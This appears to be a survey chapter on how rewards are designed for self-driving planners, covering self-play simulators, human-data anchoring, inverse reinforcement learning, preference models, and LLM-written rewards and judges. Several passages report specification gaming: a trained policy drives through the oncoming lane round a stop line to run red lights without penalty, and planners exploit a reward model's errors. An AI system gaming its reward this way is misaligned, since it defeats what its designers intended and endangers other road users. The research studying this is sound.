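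No public investigation appears to have traced a road accident to a reward function, but this is weak evidence that rewards have played no part in any. To establish the link, an investigator would need the reward function and the training records, and would have to show that the reward favoured the bad manoeuvre over a better one, as Knox and colleagues propose. The published papers make that comparison possible only for research planners.

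## Rewards when every driver in the simulator is learning

NAVSIM and similar benchmarks replay recorded traffic, so a planner's driving doesn't affect the other vehicles. In self-play, the other cars in the simulator are copies of the learning policy, and they change whenever it does. The reward function then shapes how all the traffic behaves, including who gives way to whom. A planner can drive almost perfectly among its own copies and still collide with drivers who behave differently.

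### How self-play works

Training repeats five steps:

1. The simulator places cars on a map and gives each one a destination.
2. Every car runs the same network on its own view of the road and picks an action.
3. The simulator moves all the cars at once and gives each car its own reward.
4. The training algorithm pools the cars' experience and adjusts the shared network to raise their returns.
5. All the cars use the adjusted network in the next round.

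At first the cars move almost at random. As the policy improves, the surrounding traffic drives better too, so training gets harder without anyone scripting difficult situations.

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go. But Cornelisse and colleagues noted in 2025 that most of its successes came in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that copies of itself can't find a way to beat is also safe against unfamiliar opponents. Driving is different because a good move depends on what other drivers expect.

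Suppose two cars reach a junction together, one on the main road and one on a side road. The car that crosses first gets a reward of 1, the car that crosses second gets 0.9, and a crash gives each car −10. If both wait, they lose time and get 0.8 each.

| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | −10 each | main road 1, side road 0.9 |
| Main-road car waits | main road 0.9, side road 1 | 0.8 each |

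Two conventions are stable here, one in which the main-road car always goes first and one in which the side-road car does. In either case, neither car can earn more reward by changing its behaviour alone. The pair's total reward is 1.9 under both conventions, so chance events early in training may decide which one the cars adopt. A population that lets the side-road car go first would have a perfect record in self-play, but on a real road its cars would pull out in front of people who expect them to wait.

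Changing a reward weight also has indirect effects. If a designer raises the collision penalty for every car, each car brakes more readily, which makes it less dangerous for others to push in front of it.

### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used self-play on a much larger scale than earlier driving research. Their simulator at Apple, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on one machine with eight GPUs. Its road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. The researchers estimate that the computing cost less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the total at no more than about $8,000. Training used no recordings of human driving.

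The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms:

| Term | What earns or loses reward |
|---|---|
| Goal | reaching each waypoint and the destination |
| Collision | hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, with a larger penalty at high speed |
| Off-road | leaving the road |
| Comfort | exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk |
| Lane | driving in the lane's direction and near its centre |
| Velocity | moving forward |
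| Reverse | driving backwards |
| Stop line | crossing the line at a red light |
| Time | a small penalty per step, except when the car is stationary |

Some of these terms determine driving conventions that the others would leave open. The lane term, for example, sets which side of the road the cars use. The paper's main text also mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but its detailed description covers only red lights.

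Gigaflow's traffic lights never stay red for more than 10 seconds, because discounting would otherwise make it worthwhile to run them. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 for each 0.3-second step. A 10-second wait then reduces the value of all later rewards by 28%, and a one-minute wait reduces it by 87%. A penalty large enough to stop a car from running a short red light could be too small for a long one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that cars trained on short lights also waited at the longer ones in benchmarks.

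### One network, many driving styles

At the start of each episode, every Gigaflow car draws its own random reward weights, which the network receives as an input. This is called reward conditioning. The policy chooses an action a from both the observation o and the weights w:

a ~ π(a | o, w), trained to maximise the return from w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉r₉

Suppose pulling into a gap in traffic saves time worth 0.05 in reward but carries a 2% risk of a collision. With a collision weight of 3, the expected penalty is 0.06, so the car does better to wait. With a weight of 1, the expected penalty is only 0.02, so it does better to go. The network can learn both responses because it takes the weight as an input along with the gap. An engineer can later make the car cautious or assertive by setting the weight, without retraining.

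The random weights also make the traffic more varied. Cars can't see one another's weights or destinations, so a car waiting to turn has to be ready for an oncoming car with little penalty for crashing. Gigaflow also makes up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

Later work confirms that the weights affect how the cars drive. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a similar policy and tested three settings among rule-based cars. The aggressive setting, with a collision weight of 0.2 and no comfort penalty, reached the most goals and collided most often. The normal and cautious settings both had a collision weight of 3, but the cautious one had larger penalties for discomfort and poor lane-keeping and had to arrive more slowly. It collided slightly more often than the normal one, perhaps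 because hesitating in dense traffic is itself dangerous.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a 2026 paper on an attempt at the University of Tartu to build a system like Gigaflow, found a similar effect during training. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 made up a tenth of the traffic but took part in 49% of the collisions, compared with the 19% expected if the weights had no effect. The other driver's collision weight made little difference, so a careful driver had a limited ability to avoid a careless one.

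### What three million kilometres means

Without further training, the Gigaflow policy beat the best earlier planners on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. Waymax is a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 15 and attributed each to faulty data, other vehicles running red lights or pedestrians walking into the car.

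In simulation, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The two figures are hardly comparable, because all the road users in that test were copies of the policy, with reward weights that put safety first and less random disturbance than in training. The test shows how well the policy drives among its own copies. The benchmarks, which use rule-based and recorded road users, are better evidence of how it handles other drivers.

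### Traffic rules that emerged, and some that didn't

The Tartu researchers want to run their planner on a real car in their city, so they trained it on a detailed map with 436 kilometres of lanes. They tried two network designs, each with about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's. Both did much worse than Gigaflow:

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
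| Driving score, CARLA test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Driving score, CARLA Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Collision rate, Waymax | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

In CARLA, the Transformer hit other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow did. It lost points mainly by taking wrong turns, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules.

To see which rules the Transformer had learned without a specific reward, the researchers placed it in situations on the Tartu map:

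| Situation | Scenes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car must turn but starts in the wrong lane | 128 | changed lanes first in all but one |
| Main-road and side-road cars would collide at constant speed | 63 | no collisions; main-road car gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waits at a crossing | 64 | stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walks over the crossing | 64 | passed behind in 71%, stopped in 14%, cut in front in 15% |

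The cars had learned to share junctions safely, but more often than not the car with right of way was the one that yielded. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 scenes, so the policy apparently didn't use them. When a pedestrian was on a crossing, the policy usually drove past behind them, which avoided a collision without the delay of stopping, and the reward has no term for frightening the pedestrian.

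The designers also deliberately gave the policy no reason to stop at an empty junction, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. CARLA, however, requires cars to stop at stop signs. The researchers watched 117 of the resulting violations. In 62%, there was nobody to give way to. In 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or beyond the line, and in the remaining 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation. Only the last group clearly fails the designers' own standard. A reward for giving way would address those failures, but the researchers have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

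The policy learned to exploit a flaw in the red-light penalty. The simulator penalises a car for crossing a stop line while the light is red, but the line spans only the lane that enters the junction. Some cars swung into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty.

Under the published weights, a car can lose less reward by going round a red line through the oncoming lane than by crossing it. At the maximum settings, which the tests used, the penalty for crossing the line is 1. If the simulator compares the car's heading with the direction of the oncoming lane, the penalty for driving the wrong way is about 0.025 per 0.1-second step, or 0.25 per second. A detour of under four seconds therefore incurs a smaller penalty than crossing the line.

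This exploit accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others arose because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The researchers suggest a further penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would make the detour pointless. They could not explain why Gigaflow, whose traffic-light reward seems very similar, had so few violations.

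### More practice with the same drivers

The Tartu researchers suggest longer training and larger networks as one way to close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the effect of longer training alone. They trained one policy on a simple reward with terms for reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. They trained another on a complex reward, modelled on Gigaflow's, that also had terms for comfort, lane position, speed and reversing. Both rewards had fixed weights, and both policies trained for 100 billion steps, counting each car's steps separately.

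The researchers then tested saved versions of both policies on 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions. The policy with the simple reward caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among rule-based cars that follow their lane and keep a set gap, and that rate did not improve steadily as training went on. The policy with the complex reward showed the same pattern, with a larger difference between the two settings, so the additional terms did not prepare the policy better for unfamiliar drivers.

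Part of the gap may come from the traffic itself. The researchers also scored planners from 0 to 100 on reaching the goal safely and driving well:

| Planner | Among copies of the self-play policy | Among rule-based cars | Among recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy, simple reward | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |

PDM never trained with the self-play policy, but it also scored highest when the other cars were copies of that policy. Replacing the copies with rule-based cars lowered PDM's score by 17% and the self-play policy's by 22%. The copies are probably easier for any planner to share a road with, so the 5-point difference between the two drops is a better measure of the self-play policy's overfitting than its full 22% drop.

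The lack of steady improvement is stronger evidence against relying on scale. More self-play adds experience of driving among copies of the same policy, which contains little information about drivers who behave differently. Gigaflow did well among rule-based cars after ten times as many training steps, but it also trained with random reward weights and erratic drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues credit the random weights. The Tartu policies also had random weights and still did poorly, so variety without enough training may not be enough either. None of these experiments varies the amount of training and the variety separately.

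*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with random reward weights in more varied simulated traffic, which included rule-based cars with different driving styles, jaywalkers, crashed vehicles and roadworks. The reward also included explicit penalties for running red lights and for not staying below a set speed for long enough at stop signs. The policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. On InterPlan, a set of unusual and difficult scenes, it scored 70.9, against 63.7 for the best earlier planner.

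These results give little evidence of how well the planner handles truly unfamiliar drivers, because both benchmarks use the same type of rule-based car as the training did. They also don't show whether the red-light penalty worked, since nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Recordings of human driving can supply the customs that a simple reward leaves open. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small network to imitate recorded driving. They then used this network, called the anchor, to guide self-play. Their reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The full training objective was

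maximise average return − λ × D, where D = Σ h × ln(h / p)

For each possible action, h is the probability that the anchor takes it and p is the probability that the policy does. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two agree, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

In the junction example, suppose the anchor goes first on the main road 90% of the time. A policy that waits 90% of the time has a D of 1.76, while one that goes first 80% of the time has a D of 0.04. The two customs earn the same reward, so even a small penalty favours the human one, which may be why so little human data was enough.

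The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. The first two columns of results show driving among recorded road users, who don't react to the car. The last column shows driving among copies of the same policy.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
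| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 52 days, imitation without self-play | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Thirty minutes of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little difference. The share of collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, also fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

The anchored cars left the road about twice as often as ordinary self-play cars, though, and took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. Cornelisse and colleagues regard the slower driving as an improvement, because discounting makes ordinary self-play cars rush. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored cars still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

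The recordings came only from the Waymo cars that collected the data, because their tracks are usually the most accurate. The anchor therefore reflects one fleet's driving in a few American cities. The test scenes came from the same dataset, so it isn't clear how well the method would work where driving customs differ.

### Anchoring to a model of human traffic

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, used a larger anchor, a model that had learned from Waymo's full training set to predict how everyone in a scene will move. Their reward combined a bonus for reaching the goal, penalties of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a likelihood reward:

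likelihood reward = α × ln(probability that the model gives to the car's action)

where α (alpha) is a weight. They also penalised divergence from the model's probabilities.

Waymo's realism score measures how closely simulated traffic matches recordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, the anchored policy 0.741, and the best imitation model in the comparison 0.766. The anchored policy was about 50 times smaller than the imitation model and ran about ten times as fast. Its collision rate was 3.6%, close to the 3.8% for ordinary self-play.

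Almost all the gain came from the divergence penalty. In a separate comparison, self-play with the task reward alone scored 0.70 for realism, adding the likelihood reward gave 0.69, and adding the divergence penalty instead gave 0.73. This is likely because people in the same situation do different things. If 60% of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and 40% on the right, a car maximises the likelihood reward by always going left, but has zero divergence only if it goes left 60% of the time. With the divergence penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching the goal raised realism slightly, to 0.74.

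Both methods of adding human data penalise only differences in actions, so they lack the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved for a broader penalty. They also train the policy to resemble recordings, which isn't the same as driving well. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while the simulated car legally continued along the road and received a low score for its position on the map. Where sensor errors make a recorded car appear to crash, the realism score can favour a policy that repeats the crash.

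Human data may not be necessary to make simulated cars drive realistically. TerraZero (Wu and colleagues), which shares several authors with SPACeR, reached a realism score of 0.740 for vehicles with no human demonstrations and a collision rate of 0.6%. It relied instead on a longer list of reward terms, random weights and scripted road users, all of which someone had to design. Human data still made a clear difference for pedestrians and cyclists, where SPACeR, which uses it, scored 0.729 and TerraZero scored 0.688.

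## Rewards inferred from people or written by AI models

In anchored self-play, human recordings limit how a policy acts, but engineers still write its reward. Other researchers try to get the reward from people, or from AI models trained on human text and images. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) credits one such method with avoiding the difficulty of writing driving rewards by hand. These methods may only replace that difficulty with another, because each depends on limited data and on an assumption about how people choose.

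| Approach | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | recorded driving | a reward that makes the recorded driving likely |
| Learning from comparisons | pairs of paths, with people's choices | a reward that predicts the choices |
| Inverse reward design | a hand-written reward and the scenes its designer had in mind | a range of rewards the designer might have meant |
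| Rewards from AI models | a task description, or a camera image and a planned path | reward code, or a score for the path |

### Inferring a reward from recorded driving

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used driving as an example of a task where people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down. They assumed that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to the car in front. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy on those weights and repeats until that margin is small.

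At that point the planner's average features nearly match the expert's. Lecture notes from McGill University (2024) state that if the differences between the two sets of averages add up to at most ε (epsilon), and no true weight is larger than 1, the planner's return is guaranteed to be within ε of the expert's. The planner can therefore drive about as well as the expert even if the algorithm never finds the expert's reward.

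Real drivers are inconsistent, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated better paths as more likely, not certain:

probability of a path = e^(its reward) ÷ sum of e^(reward) over all possible paths

To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares the recordings with the model's predictions:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature's average in the recordings − its predicted average)

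In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. The model predicted the drivers' next turns, routes and destinations.

A reward can predict drivers' behaviour well without being the right one. Suppose the recordings show drivers approaching a slow lorry and either keeping back or closing up and then braking. Two candidate rewards both subtract 1 per second of delay. Reward A also subtracts 1 for each second spent too close. Reward B ignores closeness and subtracts 2 for each metre per second squared of harsh braking.

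| | Seconds too close | Harsh braking | Delay | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry: keeps back | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Lorry: closes up, then brakes | 4 | 2 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Car cuts in: brakes hard | 1 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −8 |
| Car cuts in: eases off | 4 | 0 | 2 | −6 | −2 |

Both rewards predict that drivers behind the lorry will keep back 88% of the time. If they do, more recordings of the same scene can't distinguish the two rewards. But when another car cuts in, a planner with reward A brakes hard, while one with reward B eases off.

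The fitting algorithm will still produce an answer. If the penalties for closeness and braking start at zero and the delay penalty stays fixed, the update above settles on 0.8 for closeness and 0.4 for braking, so the car brakes hard. If the engineers had measured braking in kilometres per hour per second, the same update would have settled on penalties that make the car ease off. The drivers behave identically in both cases, so the planner's choice depends on the engineers' unit of measurement.

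The designer also has to choose the features. If drivers slow down near schools and no feature represents schools, the algorithm will attribute the slowing to something else. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network. The network can represent more kinds of preference, but it can also fit the same recordings with more reward functions.

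The model also treats the 12% of cases in which drivers close up in the example as noise, meaning occasional lapses by everyone, but they could be the normal driving of one person in eight who is always in a hurry. Researchers still use the approach for city driving, for example in *TreeIRL* (2025), which combines it with a search over possible manoeuvres.

### Asking people to compare paths

Recordings contain only what people can do and chose to do. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people find some behaviour hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and struggle to score a path numerically. People find it easier to pick the better of two paths.

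Most methods turn these choices into a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With R(A) as the total reward of path A,

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

The probability that a person chooses path A is 50% if the paths have equal rewards, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward function to make people's choices as probable as possible. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses this formula to learn from annotators who pick the more ethically appropriate of two simulated drives.

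A person's choice between two paths gives at most one bit of information, so ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024 possible rewards. Sadigh and colleagues therefore had their algorithm construct the questions. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible reward weights and generates the pair of paths whose comparison should rule out the largest volume of them. In simulated driving, this method approached the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose questions this way or didn't generate new paths for them. The researchers also tested it with people.

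In the lorry example, the choice of question matters a great deal. Asking someone whether to keep back or close up gives no evidence about whether reward A or reward B is right. Suppose instead that the question is about the car that cuts in, and the person prefers to ease off. That answer has a 5% probability under reward A and over 99% under reward B, so if the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, B is now about 95% likely.

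In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combine demonstrations with comparisons because they consider good demonstrations hard to obtain and comparisons alone very inefficient.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons constrain the order of whole clips but don't determine the reward for each step. If someone prefers a clip in which the car yields and then accelerates smoothly, the answer doesn't show which of the two they liked. The paper's method also asks people for their reasons and trains the reward model to predict both the preferences and the reasons.

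The Bradley-Terry formula also doesn't distinguish near-indifference from strong disagreement. If 60% of people prefer path A and 40% prefer path B, the fitted difference in reward is 0.41, whether everyone is nearly indifferent or both groups feel strongly. Those situations are very different for a question like how close to pass a cyclist.

Recent driving results are modest. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trained a reward on comparisons of two-second clips as a baseline for its own method. Planners trained with this reward had average driving scores of 66 ± 39 in an emergency-braking scenario and 49 ± 28 in a left turn. Two seconds is often too short to show whether pulling out was a good decision.

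Some papers that mention preferences don't collect them from people. In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a program scores the planner's candidate paths, keeps the quarter closest to the expert's path, and sorts those into groups using two fixed score thresholds. The paper uses a training method from preference learning but derives the preferences from a hand-designed score and one recorded driver.

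### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer has written as evidence of what the designer wanted. This evidence is reliable only for the scenes the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to favor dirt paths over grass. She never considers lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. The robot later encounters lava on the shortest route and drives into it.

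Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training scenes:

P(written reward | true reward) = e^(β × V) ÷ Z

V is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training scenes. β (beta) sets how good a designer Alice is assumed to be. Z is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

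Alice's training scenes contain no lava, so two possible true rewards that differ only in their weight on lava have the same V and the same Z. Her written reward therefore gives no evidence for one over the other. The robot should be confident about the weights on grass and dirt but uncertain about the weight on lava.

Suppose the target is worth 10 and each square of dirt costs 1. The short route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and the long route crosses eight squares of dirt. Three weights on lava are equally likely:

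| True weight on lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | 2 |
| 0, as written | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 26 | 2 |

The short route scores 6 on average over the three weights and the long route scores 2, so a robot that maximises the average still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route whose lowest score is highest, which is the long one.

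Another experiment tested a form of reward hacking. In training, the robot's two sensors give matching readings for every type of terrain. In the new map, some squares register as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. If the written reward relies on the first sensor, a robot that follows it literally may head for those squares. A reward based on the other sensor would have worked just as well in training, so the cautious robot goes to a target that registers on both.

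The method reduced visits to lava even when the robot had no lava detector and had only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when the written reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. On a road, a planner that treated every new kind of obstacle as dangerous would stop often. The method also works only if the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features.

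### One reward per scene

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) used the same idea to make tuning easier. Engineers usually look for one set of weights that works in every test scene, and a change that fixes one scene often breaks another. Their method lets the designer write a separate reward for each scene, then infers a common reward by multiplying the evidence from all of them.

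Suppose a robot needs a penalty for passing close to people. In a wide corridor, any penalty above 4 produces the path the designer wants, and the designer writes 20. In a narrow doorway, any penalty below 7 works, and the designer writes 2. Neither number works in both places, nor does their average, 11. The inference favours values between 4 and 7, because a penalty in that range produces the same path as 20 in the corridor and the same path as 2 in the doorway.

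Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to design rewards for a grid world and 60 to design rewards for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Designing rewards for one scene at a time took 51.4% less time on average than designing for all the scenes at once. In new scenes, the resulting rewards also had 69.8% less regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best possible path. Applying the inference to rewards people wrote for all the scenes at once also helped, but less.

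The researchers showed participants the path to aim for, so the study left out the problem of deciding what the robot should do. In further tests, the method was clearly faster with five scenes but not with three, seven or nine. It helped most when each scene contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When every scene contained all five, designing one scene at a time was about as hard as designing for all of them together.

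### Searching for scenes where the reward misleads

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, applied inverse reward design to a simple driving task, in which a car moves to the leftmost lane past other cars and traffic cones. After the designer writes a reward, the algorithm works out which other rewards would explain it. It then proposes the scene in which the designer's next answer should be most informative:

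information gained = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer's answer

With rewards A and B from the earlier example, the information gain would be zero for the lorry scene and almost one bit for the scene with the car cutting in.

He and Dragan tested this method with fourteen robotics experts from their own university, who designed rewards as weighted sums of six terms. The experts worked on scenes from the method, random scenes and the most crowded scenes available. In new scenes, the researchers then counted violations of seven rules, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the method's scenes led to the fewest violations.

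Crowded scenes were less useful because earlier versions of the reward had usually dealt with them already. In one of the revealing scenes, the current reward led to a crash on a fairly empty road with two other cars. A search for rule violations would have missed several others, in which the car broke none of the seven rules but narrowly avoided a collision, and the experts rated its behaviour as poor.

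The search takes a lot of computation because the algorithm has to plan a path for every candidate reward in every candidate scene. With 1,000 rewards and 100 scenes, it has to solve 100,000 planning problems. This was feasible for a simple car model with other vehicles moving at constant speed. He and Dragan leave open how to run the search when each reward requires its own run of reinforcement learning, as it does for most planners described so far.

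### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions directly. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a short task description, and GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in Python. *Eureka* trained a policy on each one, measured how well the policy did the task, and returned the best reward function to GPT-4 with a record of how each term had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds.

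In Eureka, a language model writes reward functions as code, then revises them using the trained policy's results and a record of each reward term's value during training. The method was tested on 29 simulated robot tasks, none of which involved driving, and its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of them. Without the record of individual terms, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

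*Eureka* needs someone to supply a measure of success in advance, which is reasonable for a task like opening a door. For driving, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *REvolve*, since anyone who could write a good measure of driving could probably write a good reward. Even a simple measure can miss what people want. When Ma and colleagues let a person guide the search with written comments, the resulting simulated humanoid ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the version with the best score.

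Hazra and colleagues replaced the measure of success with human judgement. GPT-4 wrote driving rewards, and the researchers trained a policy on each in a simulator. People then watched pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, chose the better one and ticked boxes for what they liked or disliked. GPT-4 used this feedback to change one term of a successful reward or to combine terms from two. The process ran for seven generations of 16 rewards each.

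A new group of people compared the best driver from each method. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| *REvolve*, human feedback | 1575 |
| *REvolve*, automatic feedback | 1529 |
| *Eureka*, human feedback | 1499 |
| *Eureka*, automatic feedback | 1411 |
| Hand-written reward | 1397 |

Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A gap of 178 points means people would prefer the *REvolve* driver to the one with the hand-written reward about 74% of the time. The 11-point gap to the human driver means a nearly even split.

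That near tie did not hold in heavier traffic. A new policy trained there with the best reward scored 0.68 on a hand-written measure of driving quality, not far below the human driver's 0.75. But its drives lasted an average of only 135 steps out of a possible 1,000, while the human completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, so the reward may not be the cause. The small gap in scores also shows that the hand-written measure did little to penalise drives that ended early.

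The search took roughly 5,600 GPU-hours, with each generation running for about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, and the researchers ran it with only two random seeds. *DriveMind* warns that language models may write invalid or overfitted reward code, and that the automatic version could reinforce its own biases. But an engineer can read each term of the code, unlike a neural network, and run the crash-versus-idle test on it before training anything.

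### Vision models as judges

Some AI models score each path themselves instead of writing a formula. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with about a billion parameters to do this. It receives the front camera image, the car's motion, a navigation instruction and a planned path. It writes out its reasoning, then scores the path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and other qualities. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, added many examples of bad driving to the training data because ordinary recordings contain few.

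Most of the training labels came from existing rules. NAVSIM's simulator supplied the components of PDMS, and a formula checked whether the path ended near where the human driver's did. A larger vision-language model judged whether the path ran a red light or crossed a solid line. The small model therefore largely learned to reproduce a hand-written score, including its gaps. But it can score a path from an image, without the detailed map and object labels that the rules need.

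On test scenes, the model matched the collision labels 80.6% of the time and the labels for staying on the road 81.2% of the time. Its progress estimates were off by 0.23 on average, enough to change PDMS by about 0.10. It matched the legality labels 97.6% of the time, but those labels came from another AI model, so this figure measures agreement between two models rather than knowledge of traffic law.

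Chen and colleagues then used the model's predicted PDMS as a training reward and tested the planners in closed loop on Bench2Drive. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Plus PDMS predicted by the model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Plus PDMS computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Plus rule-based PDMS and the model's scores for instructions and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

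On a benchmark it had not been trained on, the learned reward raised the driving score about three-quarters as much as the rule-based reward did. Adding its scores for following instructions and traffic law to the rule-based reward worked best, because PDMS covers neither. These results are good evidence that a learned reward can be useful where rules are missing or incomplete.

Comfort fell sharply with all three rewards, and most with the one that gave the best driving score. Chen and colleagues left comfort out of their test of the model because nearly every path passes PDMS's comfort check. A learned copy of PDMS therefore has almost no examples of uncomfortable rides to learn from.

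Other vision-language judges learn from people's choices. *DriveCritic* (2025) picks the better of two paths, using camera images, a map and two of the EPDMS subscores. To teach it to explain its choices, the researchers gave GPT-5 the human answer and asked it to write the reasoning. These explanations may sound convincing but differ from the reasons people had. *DriveJudge* (2026) evaluates metrics on 862 pairs from the DriveCritic project, which GPT-4 labelled and people checked. Its researchers removed pairs with no clear preference, so the test is a poor measure of performance on close calls, where a judge would be most useful.

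### How planners exploit a judge's errors

A reward model with small average errors can still be a poor guide, because optimisation favours the paths that it overrates. Chen and colleagues' results show signs of this even without further training. They had an existing planner propose four paths for each scene and let their model choose one:

| Path used | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
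|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's usual output | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| Chosen by the reward model | 98.0 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| Best of the four | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.0 |

The model's choices made more progress but were slightly worse on all three safety measures. They achieved only 0.2 of the 2.7 points available. This may be because progress is easy to see in a planned path, while a narrow miss and a collision look much alike from one camera.

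Suppose a planner proposes one safe path and three that crash, and the judge overlooks each crash one time in five. If the crashing paths travel further than the safe one, the judge will rank any crash it overlooks above the safe path. If its errors are independent, it will choose a crashing path 49% of the time, or 96% of the time with 15 crashing paths instead of three. Real planners propose far fewer crashes, but reinforcement learning repeats the selection many thousands of times and makes the overrated paths more common.

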